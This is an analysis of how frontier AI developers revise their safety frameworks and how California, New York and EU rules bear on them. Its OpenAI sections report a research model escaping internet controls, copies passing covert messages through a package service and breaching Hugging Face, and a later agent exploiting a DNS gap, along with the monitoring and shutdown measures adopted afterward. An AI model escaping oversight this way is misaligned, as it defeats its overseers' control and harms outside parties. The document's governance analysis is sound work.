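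By version 3.0, the revisions had also removed autonomy, one of the four original domains. Google DeepMind still considers a model's ability to act independently when it assesses other dangers, and the stealth threshold partly covers that ability. But a highly autonomous model that is not especially good at hacking, AI research or concealment would no longer reach a threshold because of its autonomy alone. Version 3.1 also merged misalignment, previously a separate exploratory domain, with machine learning research. This seems less of a loss, because the two involve similar threats and safeguards.

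Google DeepMind can use weaker security than the new standard without breaching its framework if it judges that security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. It can also do so if it thinks the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

Google DeepMind also says it can't always anticipate what safeguards models beyond the current frontier will need, so it may decide on specific measures only "when a T/CCL is reached", meaning when a model reaches either kind of threshold. In 2024, Dragan and colleagues promised to keep matching specific safeguards to thresholds. Two years later, the company had done much of this for security, but for deployment it had mainly written a procedure for choosing and reviewing safeguards.

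### xAI's revised policy

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised policy within about three months. That made it due in May. This was one of the most checkable promises any developer had made, because it had a date and a public product, although xAI did not specify what the revision would add.

xAI seems to have published the revised version in August, about three months late. A delay of that length matters more for a framework than for most documents. Until the revision appeared, xAI was developing and releasing models with only a draft in place.

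It is harder to say how much the revision improved on the draft. METR wrote in its March 2025 survey that xAI relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, and repeated the sentence in December, after the revision. This reliance could be a strength, because a score on a named benchmark is easier to check than a general description of danger. But in the revision, xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which leaves it free not to use them.

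According to METR, as of December xAI still had not set conditions for halting development or a schedule for its evaluations, and had not said it would try to draw out a model's full capabilities when testing it. Testing that doesn't do this can make a model look less capable than it is, which weakens the benchmarks.

xAI also replaced its dated promise with a looser one. In the revised framework, it wrote that it intended to publish updates as it adopted more strategies for managing risk. It could not miss a deadline again because it no longer had one.

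### Magic's benchmark trigger

Magic promised to add a full set of tests and safeguards once its models pass 50% on LiveCodeBench. It had already named the dangers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and survive on their own, and possibly assistance with biological weapons. It described the worrying level of each only in "high-level, illustrative" terms, and committed to developing detailed tests with expert advice "prior to deploying frontier coding models".

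The plan made sense for a small company. Testing whether a model can help make biological weapons or copy itself is expensive, and a model that is weak at coding is unlikely to be able to do either. A coding benchmark is cheap to run and gives an early sign that more serious testing is needed.

Magic also requires its engineers to tell its leadership and board immediately if a model exceeds the threshold on either the public benchmark or Magic's private ones. A staff member reports to the board every quarter on the models' scores and the company's progress in carrying out its policy. The board should therefore know when Magic has to act on its promise, but Magic did not promise to publish the reports.

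Magic had not revised its policy by December 2025 either. It was late only if one of its models had passed the threshold by then, and the public record doesn't show whether any had.

Magic's policy also lets the company raise the threshold if public evidence emerges that models above it can spread freely without posing a significant catastrophic risk, and lets it change the benchmarks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 48% and Magic then raises the threshold to 70%. If the next model scores 60%, Magic still doesn't have to write the tests.

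This flexibility is reasonable because expensive tests on one more model may achieve little if many companies have already released models at that level and no serious harm has followed. The board must also approve any change, with input from outside security and safety advisers. Still, the revision clause exists mainly to let the company postpone a stricter policy.

### OpenAI's first revision

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described the framework as a living document, which implied that it would change but did not commit OpenAI to any particular change.

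OpenAI released version 2 of its framework in April 2025. According to METR, it tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement now has its own thresholds, but OpenAI dropped persuasion, which the 2023 version had tracked.

OpenAI also simplified its scale. Under the earlier version, it rated o1-preview and o1-mini as "medium" risk for helping experts plan known biological threats. Version 2 has only the High and Critical thresholds. This makes it clearer which models need safeguards, but readers can no longer see a model's rating rise before it reaches High.

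The revision left much of OpenAI's framework unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should have done its yearly review by April 2026. In May, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fitted the rules in California and the EU. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. If OpenAI did the review, it apparently found that framework good enough. Three months later, it announced that it needed a broader approach.

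### The Hugging Face incident and Astra

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible. Copies of the model that were supposed to be isolated from one another left each other messages in an internal service for storing software packages, and used the same service to reach the internet.

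OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company having underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it announced its new approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

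OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

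Finally, OpenAI promised to "evolve our Preparedness Framework" to combine these safeguards and better reflect future models. It set no deadline for the updated framework and almost no standard for judging it.

### Did OpenAI owe any of this?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required some of the safeguards, but not the rewrite. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra, it was applying the framework's existing rule for Critical models.

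The 2025 version also required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified the safeguards and security controls for that level. This works as a duty to strengthen the framework, with a penalty for delay.

Whether OpenAI kept to this depends on when Astra "reached" the threshold. In August, OpenAI wrote only that Astra might have done so. It paused many Astra workloads but allowed some training and evaluation that met its new security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, calling Astra the first model it had placed at that level. Counting from that date, OpenAI set new requirements before it formally needed them. If the threshold instead counts from when OpenAI seriously suspected Astra had reached it, the company was still working out its standard while some development continued. The public documents don't give enough detail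 about August's training to settle this.

The wider monitoring went beyond what the framework specified. OpenAI required it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, which is less capable than Astra. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as its reasons for acting, not its yearly review.

OpenAI changed its rules after a research model escaped while nobody was monitoring it. It presumably could have asked in April what would happen in that situation, which is a reason to doubt how much yearly reviews achieve by themselves.

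### Has OpenAI finished the rewrite?

On 28 September 2026, six weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

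By then, an incident with another model had tested the August safeguards. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff did not stop the work for about another two and a half hours. If this alert was in the highest category, that was far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed in August. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

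On 18 November, OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and require a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Research models train without internet access because OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. If monitoring detects a model reaching the internet, the system now stops the work automatically, which should prevent a repeat of the September delay.

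Staff can also stop a research model through a central system called the Control Room. It cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the researchers built a stop function into their own programs. If the Control Room fails, frontier research models stop.

These are substantial improvements, and they affect how OpenAI trains models now. But the November document does not replace the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished rewrite by late November, though it isn't late, since it never set a date.

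The missing document still matters because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group formally reviews each proposed change to the framework and makes a recommendation. Until OpenAI writes the new practices into the framework, it may be able to relax them without that review.

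## Does any law require frameworks to be strengthened over time?

Only the European Union's rules come close to requiring this. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must keep their frameworks "state-of-the-art", describe the safeguards that higher levels of risk would need, and forecast when their models will pass the highest risk level they have reached so far. California requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and publish a reason for any major change, but the change may weaken the framework. A nearly identical law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027.

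| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, alongside a new state office | AI Office, under the AI Act |
| Review | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least every 12 months, or sooner after certain events |
| Must the framework become stronger? | Only "as appropriate" | Only "as appropriate" | Yes, if it has fallen behind the state of the art |
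| May a developer lower a commitment? | Yes, with a published justification | Yes, with a published justification | Only if the framework still meets the standard |

### California: a yearly review and a reason for each change

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, regulates developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its rules on frameworks apply only to those whose revenues, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up like Magic is probably too small for the framework rules to apply to it, however capable its models are.

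Each of these large developers must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. One is revisiting and updating the framework, including "any criteria that trigger updates", so a developer with no such criteria can apparently leave them out. Another is defining capability thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A developer can therefore define a higher threshold in advance but doesn't have to.

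SB 53 also requires the developer to "review and, as appropriate, update" its published framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification".

Neither duty stops a company from lowering its standards. Northfield AI, the fictional company whose managers read through their framework once a year, could carry on much as before, because each reading would count as a review. If deleting the test that its engineers found slow was a material change, Northfield would have to publish a justification. But it could write only that the test was slow, because SB 53 sets no standard for a good justification. It could also publish the justification up to 30 days after making the change, so the public might learn of the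 weaker rule only after Northfield had begun to use it.

SB 53's duty to explain is still useful. When Anthropic withdrew its pledge to define the next safety level in advance, it disclosed this only on the last page of its policy. SB 53 was not yet law then, but it requires developers to publish their justifications "clearly and conspicuously", and a note at the back of a long document might not meet that standard.

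### What California can punish

Only California's Attorney General can bring a case, and can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

The penalties apply to four failures by a large developer: not publishing or sending a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, not reporting a serious incident, and not complying with its own framework. Missing the yearly review is not on the list. If the developer's framework promised a yearly review, though, the Attorney General might still be able to penalize a missed one as a failure to comply with the framework.

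This would be difficult to prove, because a developer doesn't have to publish the results of a review that changes nothing. The best evidence might come from inside the company. If staff who manage the risk of serious incidents have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, SB 53 bars the developer from retaliating against them for telling the Attorney General.

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, which also gives legal force to any commitment in it to strengthen the framework over time. If a company promises in its framework to add a new threshold by June and does nothing, it may face a penalty. But it could avoid the penalty by deleting the promise in May and publishing a justification.

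To keep California's law up to date with the technology, the state's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The department must report its recommendations to the legislature, whereas a developer can finish its yearly review without telling anyone.

### New York's version

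New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but thought parts of it were too vague. Under an agreement with the legislature, she signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

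New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) repeats California's rules on yearly reviews and material modifications almost word for word. A developer in New York will therefore also be able to lower a commitment if it publishes a reason. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original act set these at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

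New York's law is stricter than California's in some respects. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, while California only requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. A vague promise to improve safeguards could therefore be harder to defend in New York.

New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The office can write rules to implement the act and can consider further reporting or publication requirements. For example, it might require companies to report the conclusions of each yearly review, which California does not require. Its power to require stronger safeguards is more doubtful, because the extra requirements the act mentions are all about information.

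Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties are broad, so the EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains how to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

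Signing the Code is voluntary. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all of it, xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had declined. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and show in another way that it does. Signing is not a complete defence either, because *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

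Under the safety chapter, signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, and of every update, within five business days of confirming it. A signatory can therefore have a framework that the regulator has read but the public has not, which may explain how Mistral could sign the Code when METR had found no published framework from the company in December 2025.

Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate, that they are no longer following it, or that either will soon be true. The Code gives examples of such grounds:

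- a planned change in how the company develops models that would make the risks unacceptable
- a serious incident or near miss, involving its own models or similar ones, which suggests that the risks are already unacceptable
- a material change in what a model can do or in how well its safeguards work

Under the second example, an accident at one company can require another company to review its framework. After OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, for instance, other signatories with similar models may have needed to check whether their frameworks would have prevented it.

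In the assessment, the company first considers whether its framework suits both its current models and the way it expects to develop and use models over the next 12 months. It then lists every time it failed to follow the framework, explains why, and plans how to fix anything that could lead to further failures. A review like Northfield's, in which two managers read the document and agree that it is adequate, would not be enough.

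After the assessment, the signatory must make any update needed to keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art". This is the closest any of these rules comes to a general duty to strengthen frameworks. If other developers find a much better way to detect dangerous abilities, a company that keeps its old method may fall below the standard. The duty resembles Anthropic's "upleveling" promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards, but a regulator can check compliance and the company can't repeal the duty on its own.

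However, the standard depends on what the field can do. If the leading developers all improve their methods slowly, the state of the art will presumably rise slowly too, even if their models become dangerous quickly. The Code also allows some exceptions, such as letting a company use a less advanced method that can conclusively rule out the risk.

The Code does not prohibit a signatory from weakening a particular commitment, but the company must record how and why it changed the framework, and the framework must remain adequate and up to date. The company could therefore drop an expensive test if a better one made it unnecessary, but it would struggle to justify dropping a test only because of its cost.

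### How close is this to defining the next level in advance?

The Code groups risks into tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. For each tier, a signatory must describe in its framework, at a high level, the safeguards it would need once a model reached that tier. It must also estimate when it can reasonably expect to have a model that "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing models.

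Suppose a company has defined three tiers for biological risk, and its best model has reached the second. It must describe the safeguards for the third tier before it has a model that needs them. It might also forecast a 60% chance of passing the second tier by the end of 2027, and it would have to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind that figure. Once a model reaches the third tier, the company has to estimate when it will go beyond that tier too.

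This is a lot like Anthropic's next-level pledge, because the duty moves up a level each time the models do. The clauses on safeguards and forecasts do not themselves require a company to define a tier it has not reached, which the Code covers separately in Measure 4.1. But a company could hardly forecast when it will pass its highest tier so far, or plan for what comes next, without a higher tier in mind.

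The Code goes further than the detailed wording of Anthropic's pledge by covering safeguards as well as thresholds, and by requiring a forecast, which gives the regulator some idea of how much time is left to prepare. It is weaker in other ways. A "high-level description" might be as thin as Anthropic's 2025 outline of its ASL-4 security, and the clauses on future tiers do not require the company to publish its tests for the next tier in advance, which Anthropic had promised to do for autonomy.

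The deadline is also later than the one Anthropic set itself. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, whereas Anthropic's pledge had to be met during training, at the first warning sign.

Forecasting a date does not commit a company to having safeguards ready by then. The Code states that information about future developments is subject to change, so a company is unlikely to breach it just because a forecast was wrong. If a company repeatedly forecast distant dates and reached the forecast point sooner, that would be harder to excuse, because it must justify each estimate.

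METR (2025) published a sample to help companies write such a framework. It is based mainly on the Code and has a section for "estimated timelines to higher tiers". The details still seem unsettled. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the European Commission discussed with signatories how they should make these forecasts, and was considering combining forecasts across the industry. Combined forecasts could help a regulator notice when one company is unusually optimistic about how much time it has.

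### One company, two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep a separate legal compliance document beside their voluntary framework. The ordinary reasons for this are that a legal document has to cover subjects a voluntary policy may leave out, and that regulators need to find those subjects easily. But a company also has an incentive to put its boldest promises where it can't be fined for breaking them. SB 53 strengthens that incentive because it penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks but not for writing unambitious ones.

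A second document may not fully protect a company. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both seem to fit that definition. SB 53 has no provision for a developer with two such documents. California's Attorney General could argue that the company must comply with both, and the company could reply that it chose one of them to satisfy the law.

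The rule against misleading statements is easier to apply to voluntary promises, because it covers a developer's statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. Anthropic would probably not violate this rule if it missed a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and admitted it, but it might if it knowingly claimed to have met the goal. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a reasonable, sincere plan that fails is not a violation.

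### Enforcement so far

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Even a developer covered from that day could hardly breach the yearly review requirement before the end of 2026, but the other duties, such as publishing and following a framework, could be enforced from the start.

In September 2026, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this gap a mistake. The law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Most of the categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception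 materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

A developer can breach its own framework without causing any such harm, so the Attorney General could still ask whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework. That question would be more useful for duties to strengthen frameworks over time, because it is about the framework itself.

California's first official reports on the law are due from January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will report on serious incidents, and the Attorney General on disclosures by employees. Both will publish only combined, anonymous information, so neither report will show whether a particular company reviewed or strengthened its framework.

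GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) describes SB 53's approach as letting companies design their own risk management while giving the government power to check their claims. It presents the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for future policy. On that view, SB 53 does not need to force frameworks to improve if it shows lawmakers where the frameworks are failing. But this works only if the state uses its power to check. Companies do not have to send the state the record of their yearly reviews.

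In the EU, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, 3% of turnover is much more than California's $1 million. The EU fines are for breaking the act, not the Code, so a signatory that skipped its yearly assessment would not automatically be fined, but it would lose its easiest way of showing that it complies with the act.

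New York cannot penalise anyone under the RAISE Act until it takes effect in January.

### Would a federal law replace the state rules?

Federal law could override SB 53, which by its own terms would then not apply. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Such an order does not cancel a state law. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

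Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed doing so for three years in June 2026. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

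The Senate approach might do more to strengthen safeguards than the state laws it would replace. Under a duty of care, a company has to take reasonable precautions, and what counts as reasonable tends to rise as better precautions become common. But a duty of care does not by itself require a company to publish its framework or explain its reasons for weakening it. Unless Congress added those requirements, outsiders could lose these disclosures, which are the main benefit they get from SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

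California is considering stricter rules. Around the start of December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, and a state senator introduced a bill that would set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

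## Should future safeguards be fixed before the capability arrives?

A company should probably set safeguards in advance for the capability level just above its current models. For more distant levels, it can usefully say in advance what it will have to prove and when it will have to decide, but a detailed list of controls will probably turn out wrong. Anthropic stopped setting future safeguards in advance largely because it thinks a careful developer should not have to stop alone while others race ahead. That is a good reason not to promise a pause, but it only weakly supports leaving the safeguards undefined.

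### The case for deciding early

Building protections can take longer than the warning a company gets before a capability arrives. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy according to Williams and Freund, wrote in February 2026 that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that called for ASL-4 protections within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Karnofsky concluded that the requirement was unreasonable. One could as easily conclude that Anthropic should have started earlier, because in 2023 it had expected ASL-4 security to take years of planning, and by 2026 it still had not written the standard.

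A company can also set a strict standard more easily before it has a product to delay. Once a model is ready to sell, every week spent on safeguards costs money, and the people judging whether the safeguards are good enough work for the company losing that money. Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. A company under pressure can simply write a weak standard if it doesn't have one yet. If it has already published a strict one, it can still weaken it, but people can notice and criticise the change.

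Early standards also give outsiders time to prepare. Anthropic had hoped that by the time it reached the higher levels, governments would help with safeguards that no company could build alone. A security agency can hardly plan that help if it doesn't know what the company will need. Karnofsky himself defends the rule on outside review of Risk Reports with a version of this argument. The rule applies only once Anthropic has a highly capable model, but he thinks that announcing it early pushes Anthropic to practise now and tells potential reviewers that there will be work for them.

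### Did it work for ASL-3?

Anthropic says its policy drove it to develop the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it could put the ASL-3 protections in place at reasonable cost. According to Karnofsky, researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because the policy created pressure to make models resist jailbreaks. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and get partners who offer Claude on their own platforms to use them too. Most of these people had other priorities, he says, and the public goal gave them a common reason to cooperate.

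It is harder to say what would have happened without the policy. Karnofsky is well placed to know, but he helped develop the idea of such policies, so he has a stake in the answer. Other companies built similar classifiers. They may have been following Anthropic's example, which would mean the policy achieved more than Anthropic's own safeguards, or the whole industry might have built classifiers without it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own frameworks within months of Anthropic, so there is no leading developer without a framework to compare Anthropic with.

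The best comparison is between Anthropic's work on ASL-3 and its work on ASL-4. Karnofsky reports that the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared when the company turned to ASL-4, because the goals were "daunting and abstract". Anthropic had described ASL-3 in some detail and left ASL-4 largely undefined, which suggests that a definition helps. But ASL-3 was also achievable, and ASL-4 may not have been, so either difference could explain the lost urgency. Karnofsky gives more weight to achievability, comparing the work to a race in which a runner does better by aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

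Having the standard ready also helped Anthropic act under uncertainty. The company switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If it had waited for proof of danger before designing the safeguards, its models would have spent those months without them.

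The results for security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire and build more, but Karnofsky worries that the company concentrated on a few measures against theft of model weights and neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it more broadly. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed it was less demanding, in which case he thinks Anthropic would probably have met it without the policy.

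Anthropic had not strictly fixed the ASL-3 controls either. In October 2024, it replaced many specific requirements with descriptions of the outcome it wanted, and it narrowed the security standard days before the standard took effect. The success story is therefore better evidence for setting a clear goal early than for fixing how to meet it.

### Why Anthropic stopped doing it

If thresholds do not come in neat levels, a company can treat each danger separately. Anthropic's complaint about rigidity is more serious, and its own record includes an example. In 2023, Anthropic made a model's ability to survive and spread without human help a trigger for ASL-3. A year later, it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not need ASL-3 protections, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation.

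Anthropic revised the rule through its normal procedure, so an early mistake need not be permanent. If it had been unable to revise the rule, it might have spent a great deal protecting models that did not need it. Karnofsky complains that people treat any loosening as dishonourable and would like them to judge each change on its merits. That is reasonable as long as the company explains the change well enough for people to judge it.

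Karnofsky also thinks demanding rules can distort safety work. Employees who consider a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its wording without caring about its purpose, and the effort may come at the expense of more useful work. A rule that causes a lot of trouble for little benefit can also turn people against safety policies in general.

A trigger with severe consequences for a company also affects how it assesses risk. Karnofsky writes that he felt enormous pressure to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track, because the alternative was a pause that could badly damage the company. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but the evidence was ambiguous enough that such pressure could have influenced its judgment. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong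 argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies could have settled more, but by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

This is probably the best argument against attaching a large penalty to a threshold that the company itself interprets, but it is less convincing as an argument against the safeguards. An outside body could decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, or the company could start work on the safeguards well before a model reached it, so that crossing it would not mean a sudden stop.

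### If one developer waits

Anthropic's collective-action argument has five steps:

1. The risk to the world depends on all the leading developers together.
2. At higher levels of capability, a developer may be unable to build strong enough safeguards without slowing down.
3. If it slows down alone, its competitors will carry on.
4. The developers with the weakest protections will then set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.
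5. The world could therefore end up less safe than if the careful developer had continued.

Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a careful company makes the world less safe by building a model depends on how its risk combines with other companies' risks. Suppose a careful company's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless company's model has a 4% chance. If the first company to finish dominates the field, so that only its model matters, the careful company cuts the risk from 4% to 1% by finishing first. But if the careless company will build its model whatever happens, the careful company raises the total risk from 4% to almost 5% by building its own. To offset that increase, it would have to lower the risk from the careless company's model by about one percentage point, through its research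 or its influence on policy.

Anthropic's argument holds only if the real world resembles the first case or the careful company has a large influence. Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that several of them will build similar models, which is closer to the second case. The argument then depends mostly on the careful company's influence, which is hard to measure.

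People also disagree about whether competitors would carry on if one company paused. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. Later events make this look a little too pessimistic. OpenAI paused its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic later delayed a training run. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, points out that developers agreed to establish safety standards under a White House accord. But the OpenAI and Anthropic pauses lasted days or weeks, and ASL-4 security might have required one lasting years.

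A pause could also change what others do. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky expects that in the political climate of early 2026 it would have made the company look deluded and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. He thinks a company might have to pause long before it could persuade others that it was right, because the evidence of danger is likely to stay ambiguous for a long time. He does not rule out a pause in other circumstances, but does not trust himself to specify those circumstances in advance.

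Even if every step of the argument is correct, the conclusion is only that a developer should not promise to stop alone. It could still define the safeguards and promise to meet them if its competitors do. Anthropic's earlier policy included a similar condition from version 2.0 onwards, which let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones.

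Williams and Freund think relying on this escape clause would have been worse than dropping the commitment openly, because Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Karnofsky objected, more practically, that staff would have had to work under two incompatible plans, one based on what was achievable and one on what would make the risk low. These are good reasons for the company to be honest about which safeguards it expects to build, but they don't explain why it should stop describing the others in detail.

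### What a company could still promise alone

Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real but argue that Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments. It could promise a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for its Roadmap goals, or require the board's approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability. None of these promises would force it to stop while others continued. Under the current policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report only if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

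Promises about security staffing and board votes don't guarantee good safeguards. A company could assign fifty people to security and give them the wrong work, and a board could approve everything put in front of it. But a headcount is easy to check, and a recorded vote makes particular people responsible for the decision.

Anthropic could also promise to give notice before it weakens its policy. At present, it only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Karnofsky denies that the company can revise the policy whenever it likes, pointing out that he first pushed for version 3.0 a year before it appeared. If revisions take that long, publishing a proposed change two or three months early would be a small burden.

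Williams and Freund add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. They wrote this in early 2026, before Anthropic published its policy proposals for governments and Amodei called for laws to pace the whole industry.

### Fixing the controls, the argument or the date

A company can fix different things in advance, and the objections above apply to some more than others. The table gives invented examples of what a company might promise about the theft of model weights by a state.

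| What the company fixes | What it might promise | What it has to know now |
|---|---|---|
| The controls | "Before a model can automate our research, we will keep its weights on a network that lets out at most 10 gigabytes a day." | Which attacks matter most, and that this control will still stop them |
| The argument | "Before then, we will satisfy an outside reviewer that a leading state could not steal the weights." | Which attackers to consider, and who will judge |
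| The date of a decision | "Within 60 days of finding that a model is close, our board will publish a decision to proceed, restrict the model or wait." | Very little about security |

Limits on outgoing data were one of Anthropic's main ASL-3 security measures. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief who can take out only 10 gigabytes a day needs 200 days, which gives the company a good chance of noticing. Engineers can start building such a limit at once, and an auditor can test it. But it does nothing against an employee who carries out a disk, or a spy who copies the training methods instead of the weights. If those turn out to be the main dangers, the company will still be exposed even though it kept its promise.

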